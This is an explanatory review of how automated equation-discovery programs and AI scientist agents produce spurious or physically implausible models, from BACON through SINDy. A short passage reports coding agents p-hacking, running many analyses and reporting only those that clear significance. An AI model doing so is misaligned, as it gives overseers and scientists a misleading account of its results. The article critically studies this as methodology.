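# False and Physically Implausible Models from Automated Scientific Discovery, and the Role of Human Validation

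## How programs find equations, and why a good fit can mislead

Automated scientific discovery uses computer programs to propose scientific models, and sometimes to test them, with little human help. The models are often equations. A program receives measurements of a system, such as the swing of a pendulum or the concentration of a drug in the blood, and returns a formula that reproduces them. The idea goes back to BACON, a series of programs begun in the 1970s that rediscovered known laws from tables of numbers. The field now also includes AI agents, which are language models that write and run code over many steps and sometimes carry a study from the first hypothesis to the written paper. Either kind of system can return a model that is wrong despite matching its data closely, or one that breaks known physics, so someone has to check the model before anyone relies on it.

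Equation discovery is the automated search for a formula or differential equation (an equation for how fast quantities change) that describes a set of measurements. The usual technique is symbolic regression, which searches for both the shape of the formula and its constants. Ordinary regression adjusts only the constants of a shape chosen in advance, such as a straight line. *Introduction to the Special Issue on Symbolic Regression in the Physical Sciences* (Bartlett, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes uses that range from the search for new laws to fast substitutes for slow simulations. Engineers also look for closures, which are formulas that stand in for effects too small for a simulation to resolve, such as the smallest eddies in a turbulent flow.

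### The parts of an equation search

Kahlmeyer, Voigt and colleagues (2026), in *ERBench*, a benchmark for equation-finding programs, write the task as a minimisation. From a space of possible formulas, the program should pick the one with the lowest value of

average error on the data + λ × complexity.

The error is usually the mean squared difference between the formula's predictions and the measurements. Complexity is a count of terms or operators, and λ sets how much accuracy the user will trade for a shorter formula.

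An equation-finding program can only find formulas that are in its search space. Sparse regression uses a small space. The user supplies a candidate library, which is a fixed list of terms such as 1, t, t² and sin t, and the program fits the data with as few of them as possible. SINDy, the best-known method of this kind, finds differential equations. PySR, a widely used symbolic regression program, searches a larger space. It stores each formula as a tree of operators, variables and constants, keeps a population of trees, and alters and recombines the ones that score best. In newer systems, a language model writes the skeleton of a formula with its constants left open, numerical fitting fills in the constants, and the score is added to the model's next prompt.

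These spaces grow very fast. With the four arithmetic operators, one variable and one symbol for a free constant, there are 16 ways to write a formula with one operator, 5,120 with three and about 36 trillion with ten, although many of these are rewritings of one another. No program tries them all, so somebody has to decide what to leave out. Yang, Venkatachalam and colleagues (2026), in *Think like a Scientist*, built an AI agent to decide this because it is hard to get right by hand. A library that is too narrow excludes the true equation, while one that is too rich makes the search intractable.

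Kahlmeyer and colleagues measured how often the search succeeds by running five established programs at default settings on 1,000 secret formulas. PySR recovered about 29% of them, gplearn recovered 5%, and the other three recovered essentially none. On a separate set of physics formulas, PySR recovered nearly all of those with up to three operators and almost none of those with more than thirteen. Their explanation is that most such programs are guided by closeness to the data points, which makes them good at fitting curves but poor at recovering equations.

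The complexity penalty should help here, since a short formula has fewer ways to fit by accident, but it is mild when data are plentiful. *Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (Cham, Tama and Wang, 2026) uses a standard version, the Bayesian information criterion. It scores a formula as n log σ² + d log n, where n is the number of measurements, σ² the average squared error and d the number of free constants; lower is better. The paper's programs fit 3,200 measurements per problem. At that size, an extra constant adds about 8 points to the score, and cutting the squared error by a quarter of one per cent is enough to offset the increase.

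### What an AI scientist adds

In an equation search, a person sets the question and chooses the data. An AI scientist is a system of AI agents that proposes hypotheses, runs experiments or analyses, and writes up results with little human input. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) reserves the term for systems that integrate substantial parts of the scientific cycle, including revising hypotheses after the results come in. On his autonomy scale of 0 to 5, an equation finder would be at level 1, where the system performs one bounded task and humans interpret the result. At level 4, the system formulates subsidiary questions and designs the experiments, so errors can enter at many more points. King notes that present systems can produce invented references and invalid reasoning.

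### A falling body, seen for a fifth of a second

A body dropped from rest falls s = 4.905t² metres in t seconds, if air resistance is negligible. Suppose a camera records it only from 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. In that window, the straight line s = 10.79t − 5.886 is off by at most about 0.8%. If the camera's readings are accurate to 1%, a few of them will not be enough to tell the line from the law. The table also shows a third formula, s = 4.95t^1.9, which is off by at most about 0.9% in the window.

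| Time (s) | True distance (m) | Straight line (m) | 4.95t^1.9 (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −5.886 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 4.905 | 4.904 | 4.950 |
| 1.1 | 5.935 | 5.983 | 5.933 |
| 1.2 | 7.063 | 7.062 | 6.999 |
| 3.0 | 44.145 | 26.484 | 39.915 |

At 3 seconds the line is 40% too low. It is a spurious model, meaning one whose fit comes from chance, confounding or the choice of data and does not hold for other data. Here the cause is the choice of data, since almost any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. The line also gives a negative distance at time zero, which makes it a physically implausible model, one that breaks a known constraint such as consistent units, energy conservation, positivity or stability. Anyone can spot this second fault without taking a new measurement.

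A formula can have one of these faults without the other. The formula 4.95t^1.9 starts at zero, stays positive and rises steadily, so a reviewer who checked only those properties would pass it, but it is about 10% too low at 3 seconds. Bartlett and colleagues similarly list expressions that are mathematically correct but physically meaningless as a separate worry from relations that reflect spurious correlation.

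Kahlmeyer and colleagues show that both faults can appear despite a complexity penalty. They fitted polynomials to the temperature of an object over its first 35 minutes of cooling and chose among them using the Bayesian information criterion. The selected polynomial was accurate for those 35 minutes but predicted that the object would later cool below room temperature. From the same data, PySR found a formula that was much more accurate at later times, so the error came from restricting the search to polynomials rather than from the measurements.

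For the falling body, the measurements are the obstacle. A model or parameter value is identifiable if the available data could, in principle, single it out. A few readings between 1.0 and 1.2 seconds, with 1% errors, cannot do this however good the search is, but one reading at 3 seconds would do so.

The example also separates two kinds of checking that people often confuse. Verification means checking whether a model follows from its stated premises, or whether its code computes what it should. The line passes verification because it is, up to rounding, the line through the two ends of the window, which anyone can confirm by redoing the arithmetic. Validation means checking whether a model matches the real world well enough for its intended use. Between 1.0 and 1.2 seconds, the line predicts distances to within 0.8%, which may be all an engineer needs, but at 3 seconds it is useless. More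 verification would not fix the problems King describes in automated laboratories, where a simulation may implement the wrong model, or a statistical analysis may be mathematically correct but answer the wrong question.

### Why a wide search breeds false finds

A search can also produce false findings when the data contain no real effect. A statistical test at the 5% level gives a false positive in 5% of such cases. If a program runs 100 independent tests on pure noise, the chance that all of them come out negative is 0.95 to the power of 100, or 0.6%. The chance of at least one false positive is therefore 99.4%, and the expected number is five. The classical remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.05% per test and reduces the chance of any false positive to just under 5%.

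*Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* (2025) applies the same arithmetic to an AI scientist that tests ways to improve a machine-learning model. With five independent tests, the chance of at least one false hit is about 23%. In a simulation with 2,000 hypotheses and no correction, 41% of the reported discoveries were false. That share depends on how many of the hypotheses are true. For example, if 200 of the 2,000 are true and the tests detect 80% of those, there are 160 real discoveries. If 5% of the 1,800 false hypotheses also pass, they add 90 false discoveries, so 36% of the reported discoveries are false.

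The remedy requires a complete count of the tests, which is often missing when AI agents run them. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI scientists, observes that these systems now compute significance automatically, but that a typical pipeline keeps no record of the comparisons an agent tried and dropped. An agent that runs many tests and reports only the one that cleared the threshold is p-hacking, whatever its instructions were. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) reports that leading agents refused to select favourable analyses in one setting but p-hacked up to 100% of their analyses in another. It proposes correcting for this by replaying the agent on subsamples of the data to estimate how strongly the agent favours an analysis when the result looks significant.

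Equation searches seldom report significance tests, but trying millions of formulas carries the same danger. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Guided Symbolic Regression*, express it through a standard result of learning theory. With high probability,

true error ≤ error on the data + richness of the formula space + a term that shrinks as data accumulate.

Richness means, roughly, how well the best formula in the space can match random noise. Because the space grows exponentially with the depth of the formula trees, the middle term can become so large that a near-zero error on the data guarantees almost nothing about the true error. Xiao and colleagues call a formula with near-zero error on the data but a large true error a "pseudo-equation". The inequality gives only an upper bound on the true error, so it allows for pseudo-equations but doesn't show how often a search will return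 one.

A wider search can be harmless. In *Test-Time Scaling for Scientific Equation Discovery*, Lin, Lim and colleagues (2026) raised the number of formulas that a language model proposed per round from 1 to 32 on a set of biology problems. The share of problems in which every training point lay within 10% of the formula rose from 96.5% to 98.4%. Lin and colleagues warn that stronger search can overfit the score it optimises, but found no severe gap between training and test results on this benchmark.

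### What held-out data can and cannot detect

Such a comparison needs held-out data, which are kept out of the search and used only to test its result. Held-out data work well against chance hits. Each of the five hits expected from 100 tests on noise has a one-in-twenty chance of passing a second test on fresh data, so an average of 0.25 false hits remain.

This protection weakens once held-out data leak into the search. *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery* points out that code written by a language model may use the validation data by accident, and its design stores that data where the code physically cannot reach it. The leak can also be deliberate. Yang and colleagues instruct their agent to stop at the first formula whose average error on the test set is below 0.1%, and when they run it three times, they keep the run with the lowest test error. The test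 set then helps choose the formula, so it is no longer an independent check.

Even untouched held-out data have the same limits as the dataset they came from. If the camera's readings of the falling body are split at random into a training set and a test set, every test reading still lies between 1.0 and 1.2 seconds, so the line passes the test. It fails only under extrapolation, when a model is used outside the range of the data it was found from. For this reason, *Complex Equation Learner* (2026) scores formulas on two test sets, one inside the training range and one outside it.

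Cham and colleagues tested how reliable error bars are inside and outside the range of the training data. They had a language-model system find an equation for each of 109 synthetic problems from chemistry, biology, materials science and physics. They then used each equation's errors on held-out data to set error bars wide enough to contain 90% of the true values. The bars contained 89% of the true values inside the training range but an average of 63% outside it, where they contained at least 88% on only 57 problems. That number rose to 94 when the researchers kept the 24 best-scoring equations for each problem instead of one and widened the bars wherever those equations disagreed. This method still offers no guarantee outside the training range, because the bars would not widen if all 24 equations made the same mistake.

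The size of the failure varies widely. In Xiao and colleagues' tests on a model of bacterial growth, one program's error score rose from 0.37 inside the range to 45 outside. PySR's error on an oscillator grew by a factor of about four million, but only to 0.00003, which hardly matters. In *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026), physicists used PySR to turn a neural network's output into formulas. For one quantity, no formula was at once simple, accurate in range and robust outside it. But when they asked only for the boundary between two phases, a simple polynomial worked in every out-of-range test they tried.

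Extrapolation tests can also miss a wrong equation. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of x² and x² + log x, which differ by less than 0.05% at x = 100. Either equation would pass a test at large x with slightly noisy data, although the extra term may be what matters scientifically.

Confounding is harder still, because more data of the same kind do not help. Suppose doctors at a hospital give higher doses of a drug to sicker patients. A search through the records may find a simple formula in which the risk of death rises with the dose. The formula will also fit held-out patients from that hospital, because their doctors chose doses in the same way. To expose the error, somebody has to set the dose without regard to how sick the patient is. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) makes this its main criticism of AI agents for data analysis. The agents can quickly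 try different preprocessing choices, models and tests, but they have no access to the experiments that could have proved a claim false.

### The developers' own warnings

People who build these tools have begun to warn of this danger in their papers. Yang and colleagues list "over-reliance on automatically discovered equations without adequate human validation" among the possible harms of their agent, along with mistaking formulas for "ground truth" in high-stakes settings. Kahlmeyer and colleagues fear that practitioners will accept formulas "as absolute truth without experimental validation", and want them to treat each formula as a hypothesis to test. *L2G-SR* (2026) cautions that a plausible expression "is not a certificate of a physical law", and *A-SR* (2026) acknowledges that a formula can fit both training and validation data and still be fragile when conditions shift.

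These passages come mostly from ethics, impact and limitations statements, where authors name risks they can foresee. They don't measure how often experts accept a formula untested. The worry is still reasonable, because the main selling point of symbolic regression is that a person can read the result, and a short, familiar-looking formula is easy to believe. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) uses the term "scientific hallucination" for spurious equations that are elegant and accurate on limited data. Its test problems include cancer treatment and COVID-19, and its developers ask for expert review and empirical verification before anyone uses such a model in medicine or public policy. Lin and colleagues also ask for expert review and further experiments before any real-world use.

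## 1977–1993: BACON and the first test on real laboratory data

Equation-finding programs returned false formulas long before language models existed, but for more than a decade nobody counted them. *BACON* (Langley, 1977) described the first of the BACON programs, which look for laws without information about what the numbers represent. Langley's *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* presented a later version that found forms of the ideal gas law, Coulomb's law, Ohm's law and Kepler's third law. Each demonstration started from a law that physicists already knew, so it did not show how far a scientist with new measurements could trust the program's answer.

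### From planetary distances to Kepler's third law

At BACON's core are three rules, which Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, state roughly as follows:

- If two quantities rise together, compute their ratio.
- If one rises as the other falls, compute their product.
- If a quantity is nearly constant, propose that it always has that value.

The program adds each new ratio or product to the table as another column and applies the same rules to it. The computer scientist Cullen Schaffer (1993), in *Bivariate Scientific Function Finding in a Sampled, Real-Data Testbed*, works through an example with five planets, where d is a planet's distance from the sun in millions of miles and p is its orbital period in days.

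| Planet | d | p | d/p | d²/p | d³/p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 36.00 | 88.0 | 0.409 | 14.73 | 6.025 |
| Venus | 67.25 | 224.7 | 0.299 | 20.13 | 6.024 |
| Earth | 93.00 | 365.3 | 0.255 | 23.68 | 6.028 |
| Mars | 141.75 | 687.0 | 0.206 | 29.25 | 6.035 |
| Jupiter | 483.80 | 4332.1 | 0.112 | 54.03 | 6.034 |

Distance (d) and period (p) rise together, so BACON computes d/p. This ratio falls as d rises, so the program multiplies the two and gets d²/p. This product rises as d/p falls, so BACON multiplies d²/p by d/p and gets d³/p². The result hardly changes, and BACON proposes that d³/p² is constant, which is Kepler's third law.

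BACON treats a column as constant if every value is within a set percentage of the column's average. This percentage is called the tolerance. The planetary column stays within 0.1% of its average, so it passes at almost any tolerance. The program can also propose a straight-line relation between two columns if the slopes between neighbouring points are constant by the same test. In Ohm's electrical measurements, those slopes differ from their average by up to 14.1%, so BACON misses the relation at any lower tolerance.

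### Tolerances set to reach a known answer

BACON's developers demonstrated the program on three sets of real scientific data. According to Schaffer, they used a different tolerance for each (7.5%, 15% and 30%), each just high enough for the program to reach the historical law. Researchers can't choose a tolerance this way for new data, because they don't yet know the law.

Other demonstrations used invented data. Heeffer, in *Models of Scientific Discovery*, quotes the developers' admission that one planetary table was "contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly". The table had three imaginary planets, with distances D of 1, 4 and 9 and periods P of 1, 8 and 27. Heeffer points out that a quadratic, P = (11/60)D² + (17/12)D − 3/5, also fits them exactly. A quadratic can pass through any three such points, so these data could not have singled out Kepler's law. A fourth planet at distance 16 would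 have distinguished the two formulas, since Kepler's law gives it a period of 64 and the quadratic gives 69. The five real planets are more informative, because a quadratic through Mercury, Earth and Jupiter puts the period of Venus 2.6% too high and that of Mars 3.4% too low.

Langley and Zytkow's own worked example contains a wrong constant. In their idealised table for a falling body, distance divided by time squared is about 9.8. In metres and seconds it should be about 4.9, so the body in the table falls twice as far as a real one would in the same time. BACON still finds the right form of the law, but none of its rules could detect the error.

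Historical data can also mislead. Heeffer fitted a curve to Ptolemy's ancient table of how light bends as it passes from air into water. If i is the incoming angle in tens of degrees, the refracted angle in degrees is exactly (33i − i²)/4 in all eight rows. The true law involves sines, and real measurements would not have fit the quadratic exactly. Heeffer attributes the fit to somebody having smoothed the table so that each ten-degree step adds half a degree less than the step before, a pattern familiar from Babylonian astronomy. Holding back some rows as a test would not reveal the error, because those rows fit the same formula, but a historian who knows how people made such tables can recognize it.

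Heeffer also argues that much of BACON's success came from the choice of variables. His best example is the law of refraction, where the developers told the program to look at the sines of the angles. Langley and Zytkow defend the demonstrations by arguing that one small set of rules found many different laws. That supports their claim that simple rules are sufficient to find such laws, but it doesn't show how often the same rules go wrong.

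Researchers still commonly choose the settings after seeing the results. Miller and Banerjee (2025), in *The BACON system for equation discovery from scientific data*, rebuilt BACON and counted a law as found if at least one combination of settings produced it. They needed "much trial and error" to find settings that worked with up to 4% noise. Their reconstruction of the original method failed on all the noisy data except the ideal gas law at 0.5% noise.

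### One hundred new cases

Schaffer wanted to know how often BACON would succeed on real problems that its developers had not picked. He collected 352 data sets, each with two measured variables and a formula proposed by the scientist who reported them. He grouped these into 217 cases, each containing one to four data sets from the same publication. The early cases came from textbooks, dissertations, student laboratory reports and other sources. For the rest, he searched the *Physical Review* of the early twentieth century and tried to include every suitable table. He chose old issues because modern ones usually print graphs instead of tables.

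He developed his ideas on 117 cases, then fixed every program and setting before collecting 100 new cases for the test. This order ruled out the kind of tuning that had made the earlier demonstrations look better than they were.

A program scored a match if its formula had the same form as the scientist's, whatever the constants. If the scientist proposed V = 2.2I, then V = kI was a match and V = kI² was not. Schaffer called a formula of any other form "presumed spurious" and counted a refusal to answer as neither right nor wrong. The scores include fractions because a program could match the scientist on, for example, two of the four data sets in a case. When several formulas fit within the tolerance and one was the scientist's, Schaffer assumed BACON would have picked it.

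| BACON's tolerance | Matched the scientist | Presumed false | False answers per match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 37.91 | 37.16 | 0.98 |
| 30% | 33.00 | 31.33 | 0.95 |
| 15% | 24.91 | 24.25 | 0.97 |
| 7.5% | 17.75 | 13.83 | 0.78 |
| 3.75% | 12.83 | 10.33 | 0.81 |
| 1.875% | 4.58 | 4.42 | 0.96 |
| 0.9375% | 0.50 | 1.92 | 3.83 |

At a 30% tolerance, BACON matched the scientist in a third of the cases, which is impressive for a program with no built-in knowledge of physics. But it gave a presumed false answer almost as often. A scientist who followed up every answer would have spent nearly half the time on false ones.

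Tightening the tolerance from 30% to 7.5% eliminated almost half of BACON's matches but reduced the number of false answers per match only from 0.95 to 0.78. A likely reason is that a tight tolerance rejects true laws when the measurements are noisy, yet still accepts wrong formulas that happen to fit closely over a short range.

BACON's more complex formulas did worse. When it proposed a straight-line relation between columns it had constructed itself, it was right in 2.75 cases and presumed wrong in 8.83 at the 30% tolerance. At 15%, it was right in 0.75 and presumed wrong in 9.42. Schaffer therefore tried a version limited to simple power laws and straight lines between the original variables. At 30%, this version kept 30.25 of the matches and cut the false answers to 22.50.

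Schaffer then removed the search altogether. His program E computed six fixed combinations, such as y/x and xy, and reported the most constant one if it stayed within 10% of its average. He designed E after seeing the first 25 test cases, so he scored it only on the other 75. E matched the scientist in 13.00 of them and gave 9.42 false answers, while the restricted BACON, at the same tolerance, matched 10.42 and gave 8.08 false answers. These differences are too small to show that E was better, but they give no sign that BACON's search improved its results.

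### E*, a program that could decline to answer

Schaffer designed his main alternative, E*, to focus on judging formulas rather than generating them. He had first described it in 1990, in *A Proven Domain-Independent Scientific Function-Finding Algorithm*. E* has eight possible answers. Six are power laws of the form y = kxⁿ, with n equal to −2, −1, −½, ½, 1 or 2. The other two are the straight line y = k₁x + k₂ and "no relationship identified".

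E* first fits the six power laws and checks whether the best one fits clearly better than the runner-up, a property Schaffer calls distinction. The measure, D, is the variation in y that the runner-up leaves unexplained, divided by the variation that the best formula leaves unexplained. If the best formula explains 99.81% of the variation and the runner-up explains 98.91%, both fits look excellent, but they leave 0.19% and 1.09% unexplained, so D is about 5.7.

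The program then checks significance, meaning how unlikely a pattern would be to arise by chance. It adds a constant to the best power law and computes the constant's t-statistic, which is its estimated value divided by the uncertainty in that estimate. A large t, ignoring its sign, suggests that the formula needs the extra constant and is therefore wrong as it stands. E* accepts the power law if

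ln t < 0.6 ln D − 2.

With D at 5.7, t must be below about 0.4. With D at 100, t can be as high as 2.1, so a formula that stands further apart from its rivals can pass with a higher t. Schaffer plotted the development cases on a graph and drew the dividing line by eye, with no deeper theory behind it.

If the power law fails, E* tries a straight line. The line must fit better than the same formula with x^0.5 or x^1.5 in place of x, and both of its constants must have a t-statistic above 2 in absolute value. The errors that remain after fitting must also show no pattern, known as systematic lack of fit. E* checks this by fitting a quadratic to the errors, and it rejects the line if any of the quadratic's constants has a t-statistic above 5 in absolute value. In one of Schaffer's cases, the readings ran from about 1.33 to 1.36 and the line was never off by more than about 0.0005. The errors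 traced a smooth curve, although the points appear to lie on a straight line when graphed, and the scientist's formula was far more complicated than a line.

On the 100 new cases, E* matched the scientist in 31.50 and gave a presumed false answer in 10.16. Compared with BACON at 30%, it had 1.5 fewer matches and about 21 fewer presumed false answers. Of the answers E* gave, 24% were presumed false, compared with 49% for BACON.

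E* gave no answer in about 58 cases. BACON gave none in about 68 cases at the 7.5% tolerance, and its answers were still much less reliable than E*'s. Declining to answer is therefore useful only if the program declines in the right cases. Miller and Banerjee's rebuilt BACON instead loosens its tolerances when it finds nothing and tries again, so that a relationship "will inevitably be found". This helps when the user knows that a law exists. For a scientist who doesn't know, it removes a useful warning and produces more results that somebody has to check.

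### Is judging formulas harder than finding them?

Schaffer concluded that the hard part of finding formulas is knowing when to believe a candidate. Searching through the candidates was easy, because four general forms covered 70% of the scientists' proposals in his test cases. He attributed virtually all of BACON's success to its method of judging formulas, although the program's developers had written that they "hold no particular brief" for that method.

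His own figures also show how much E* was limited by its short list of formula types. Proportionalities, straight lines and pure power laws made up 51.25 of the 100 cases, so E* could not have matched the scientist in the other 48.75, however well it evaluated the formulas. Poor evaluation can account for at most 19.75 of the 68.5 cases it failed to match. Matching the rest would require a wider search, but BACON's record with complex formulas shows that a wider search without better tests adds far more false answers than true ones.

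Search is not always easy, either. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes* (1990), researchers gave 14 people the planetary distances and periods without saying what the numbers were. Only four found Kepler's third law, which BACON reaches in three steps, and a fifth came very close. PySR's 29% recovery rate on Kahlmeyer and colleagues' secret formulas suggests that longer formulas are even harder to find.

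Schaffer's claim that search is simple therefore holds for two-variable problems with a few common answers, but not for the much larger searches that came later. His point about evaluation matters more for those searches, because a larger space contains more formulas that fit by accident. Miller and Banerjee saw this when they gave their program a broader search and temperature readings with 2% noise. It returned a sprawling formula with an average squared error of 7.7 against the noisy readings but 1,366 against the true temperatures.

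### The published formula as the standard

Schaffer assumed in all his scoring that the published formula was right. He acknowledged that a scientist could be wrong and that a program's "false" answer might be a real pattern the scientist had missed, but he thought a program error was more likely because the scientist knew the subject. That is reasonable on average, but it means the test measured agreement with physicists of the early 1900s rather than truth. E* may owe some of its score to having been developed on the same journal, since its design could reflect the habits of the same profession.

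Every data set in the test came with a scientist's formula, so "no relationship" was never the published answer, and the test cannot show how often E* would find a law in data that contain none. The data were also tidier than a laboratory's raw records because they had already been published in a journal. The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Function Finding* (1990), where the collection is still public, notes that a few cases leave out points that the scientist said did not fit.

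BACON was the only published system in the test. Schaffer expected newer systems to do worse and offered to test any whose author would supply the code, but as of 1993 he had tested no others.

Some of those newer systems rejected any formula whose units did not balance. At 5% noise, Miller and Banerjee's program produced a wrong gas law with an extra factor for the amount of gas, and they suggest using such a check to catch it. But in Schaffer's collection, a check based on the reported units would almost always have rejected the scientist's own formula, because laboratories often used arbitrary units or did not know the proper ones. Ohm, for example, recorded electrical resistance in inches because he used metal strips of different lengths as resistors.

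## From 2009: Eureqa, SINDy and how much data alone can settle

Schaffer's test covered formulas linking two variables. Later programs analyzed moving systems, in which several quantities change together. In *Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data*, Schmidt and Lipson (2009) reported that their program had found energy laws for pendulums and springs from motion-tracking data, "without any prior knowledge about physics". They released the method as software called Eureqa. If the program really contained no physics, its agreement with textbook mechanics would be independent evidence that such searches find true laws.

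### A score for conserved quantities

The program looked for a conserved quantity, an expression that keeps the same value while the system moves. For a frictionless mass on a spring, the position x and the velocity v change, but the energy per unit of mass, ½v² + ½kx² (where k measures the spring's stiffness), stays the same. Searching only for constant expressions would not work, because the number 7 and sin²x + cos²x are constant too.

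Schmidt and Lipson therefore compared slopes. If a formula f(x, v) stays constant, any change in f due to x must cancel the change due to v, so

dx/dv = −(∂f/∂v) / (∂f/∂x),

where ∂f/∂x is the rate at which f changes when only x changes. The left side comes from the measurements and the right side from the formula. For the spring's energy, the right side is −v/(kx). The real mass has dx/dt = v and dv/dt = −kx, so the measured slope is also −v/(kx). The number 7 gives 0/0 on the right and so predicts no slope at all.

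The score is minus the average of log(1 + |difference between the two slopes|). A perfect formula scores 0 and all others score less. The program searched for high-scoring formulas much as PySR does today.

### Was the physics already in the score?

Hillar and Sommer (2012), in *Comment on the Article "Distilling Free-Form Natural Laws from Experimental Data"*, argued that the published score could not have worked for systems with more than two variables. A double pendulum, for example, has two angles and two angular speeds. For a pair of variables x and y in such a system, the 2009 paper's supplement calculates the formula's slope as

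(∂f/∂y + ∂f/∂x · dx/dy) / (∂f/∂x + ∂f/∂y · dy/dx).

This expression already contains the measured slope, and it always equals dx/dy. If the measured dx/dy is 2, a formula with ∂f/∂x = 3 and ∂f/∂y = 5 gives 11/5.5 = 2, and a formula with ∂f/∂x = 1 and ∂f/∂y = 7 gives 9/4.5 = 2. Every formula therefore gets a perfect score. Hillar and Sommer confirmed this on the 2009 paper's oscillator data, where every formula they tried got the same score.

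Because the program did return sensible laws, they inferred that it had used a different score, probably one with ordinary partial derivatives. They then asked what that score would reward. If the pair is a coordinate x and its own velocity v, a high score requires

v · ∂f/∂x + (dv/dt) · ∂f/∂v = 0.

Hamilton's equations, which describe mechanics in terms of energy, imply this condition. With the opposite sign, which the supplement also allowed, the condition can become Newton's second law, and the search then finds the Lagrangian (kinetic energy minus potential energy). Hillar and Sommer concluded that the claim to have used no physics "appears to be false".

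Their proof shows that the published formula cannot rank candidates in these larger systems, but not that the reported laws were wrong. The charge of hidden physics is only partly justified. For a single spring or pendulum, the condition above requires only that f stay constant, which is a very general assumption. For a double pendulum the condition is stronger, because it requires each of the two coordinate–velocity pairs to be zero, while energy conservation requires only that their sum be zero. When the double pendulum's energy is written in terms of angles and angular speeds, the two pairs cancel without each being zero, so Hillar and Sommer's reconstruction does not fully explain how the program found that energy.

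Schmidt and Lipson had decided in advance what kind of law would count as a success, and they had supplied suitable coordinates, much as BACON's developers supplied the sines for the law of refraction. The terms and constants came from the data, but selecting them also required a preference for short formulas, because the square of the energy, or any other function of it, satisfies the same condition as the energy itself.

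*Science* rejected the objection when Hillar and Sommer submitted it as a technical comment. A genetic programming bibliography lists an early version, *On the article "Distilling free-form natural laws from experimental data"* (Hillar and Sommer, 2009), and a rebuttal by Schmidt from the same year. Hillar and Sommer maintain the objection in their 2012 text and do not mention the rebuttal.

### SINDy, step by step

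SINDy makes the user's assumptions easier to see, because the candidate library lists them. Brunton, Proctor and Kutz introduced it in 2016, and the name stands for sparse identification of nonlinear dynamics. Basiri and Nicholson (2026), in *AutoSINDY*, test it on a damped pendulum with angle φ and angular speed ω, whose true equations are dφ/dt = ω and dω/dt = −0.25ω − 5 sin φ. The method has five steps:

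1. Record φ and ω at regular times and arrange them in a table X, with one row per time and one column per variable.
2. Estimate the derivatives dX/dt from the differences between neighbouring readings, usually after some smoothing.
3. Build the candidate library Θ(X), a table with one column for each permitted term, such as 1, φ, ω, φ² and sin φ.
4. Solve dX/dt = Θ(X)Ξ by least squares. Each column of Ξ holds the coefficients of one equation.
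5. Set every coefficient below a threshold to zero, fit the remaining terms again, and repeat until no more terms drop out.

Suppose the first fit for dω/dt gives 0.02 − 0.07φ − 0.26ω − 4.92 sin φ. A threshold of 0.21, the value Basiri and Nicholson used, removes the first two terms. The second fit then uses only ω and sin φ, and its coefficients should be close to the true ones. When Basiri and Nicholson ran the method with a library that contained sin φ, they got −0.252ω − 5.01 sin φ.

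SINDy drops terms whose coefficients fall below a threshold, but the size of a coefficient is a crude measure of a term's importance. Basiri and Nicholson show this by leaving sin φ out of the library and including only powers of φ and ω. A series of powers can approximate 5 sin φ, but the coefficient of φ⁵ in that series is only about 0.04. At a threshold of 0.21, SINDy dropped φ⁵ and returned a cubic equation that diverged when the pendulum started from a larger swing than any in the data. At 0.01, it kept φ⁵ and did much better. At 0.001, with powers up to the seventh, it kept 36 terms and failed even on an ordinary new swing. All these results come from noise-free data.

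### How a false term displaces a true one

Noise causes the most error in step 2. If two readings are 0.01 seconds apart and each is off by 0.01, the slope between them can be off by 2. In Basiri and Nicholson's tests, noise equal to 1% of a simple oscillator's normal variation produced errors in the derivatives equal to 45% of their normal variation, even after smoothing. At 5% noise, the errors rose to 224%.

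A newer version, weak-form SINDy, avoids estimating derivatives. It multiplies both sides of the equation by a smooth function that is zero outside a short time window, then integrates over the window. Integration by parts moves the derivative from the noisy data to the smooth function, and the integral averages out much of the noise.

This does not help when candidate terms have nearly equal values. For small pendulum swings, cos φ is close to 1, so ω cos φ is almost the same as ω. Suppose the true term is −0.5ω cos φ. The combination −0.3ω − 0.2ω cos φ fits nearly as well, and a little noise can make it fit better. A threshold of 0.21 then deletes the true term, ω cos φ, and the next fit gives all the weight to ω.

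Bao and Kutz (2025), in *Information theory and discriminative sampling for model discovery*, use Fisher information, a measure of how tightly data constrain a coefficient, to show that some stretches of a recording are far more useful than others. By their formula, readings in this example at φ = 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) carry about 160,000 times as much information about the sum of the two coefficients as about their difference. At 1 radian (57 degrees), the ratio is only 11. A few large swings can therefore be more informative than a very long recording of small ones.

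Even with noise-free data, SINDy can choose a wrong equation when different combinations of terms give nearly the same values. The Duffing oscillator in Basiri and Nicholson's study has two resting positions, and its equation contains x³. The training data stayed near one resting position, with x between 0.69 and 1.32. Over that range, x³ runs from 0.33 to 2.30, but a suitable quadratic stays within 0.008 of it. With 50 candidate terms per equation, SINDy chose a wrong equation.

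A lower threshold made this harder to notice. Basiri and Nicholson measured accuracy by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and negative for predictions worse than always giving the average. When they cut the threshold from 0.21 to 0.1, R² rose from 0.50 to 0.99 on the training data but fell from 0.47 to −2.65 on a new trajectory. SINDy found exactly the right equation when its library contained only ten polynomial terms, but to choose that library, the user would have to know in advance that the law was a polynomial.

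### AutoSINDy and the meaning of "recovery"

Basiri and Nicholson's own method, AutoSINDy, builds the library automatically. It runs PySR on three random subsets of the data and splits the resulting formulas into terms. It then goes through the terms from simplest to most complex and drops any that correlate too closely with one it has already kept. Weak-form SINDy selects the final terms from this shorter list.

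They compared AutoSINDy with three established methods on six simulated systems at eight noise levels, with 20 runs per combination, or 960 trials per method. They counted an equation as "recovered" if it predicted the derivatives on a new, noise-free trajectory with R² above 0.99. They also calculated a term score by dividing the number of true terms found by the sum of true terms found, true terms missed and false terms added. For example, an equation that has two of the three true terms and one false term scores 2/(2 + 1 + 1) = 0.5.

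| Method | "Recovered" | Average term score | Simulation with R² of at least 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSINDy | 89.7% | 0.78 | 65.8% |
| Standard SINDy | 45.0% | 0.23 | 15.2% |
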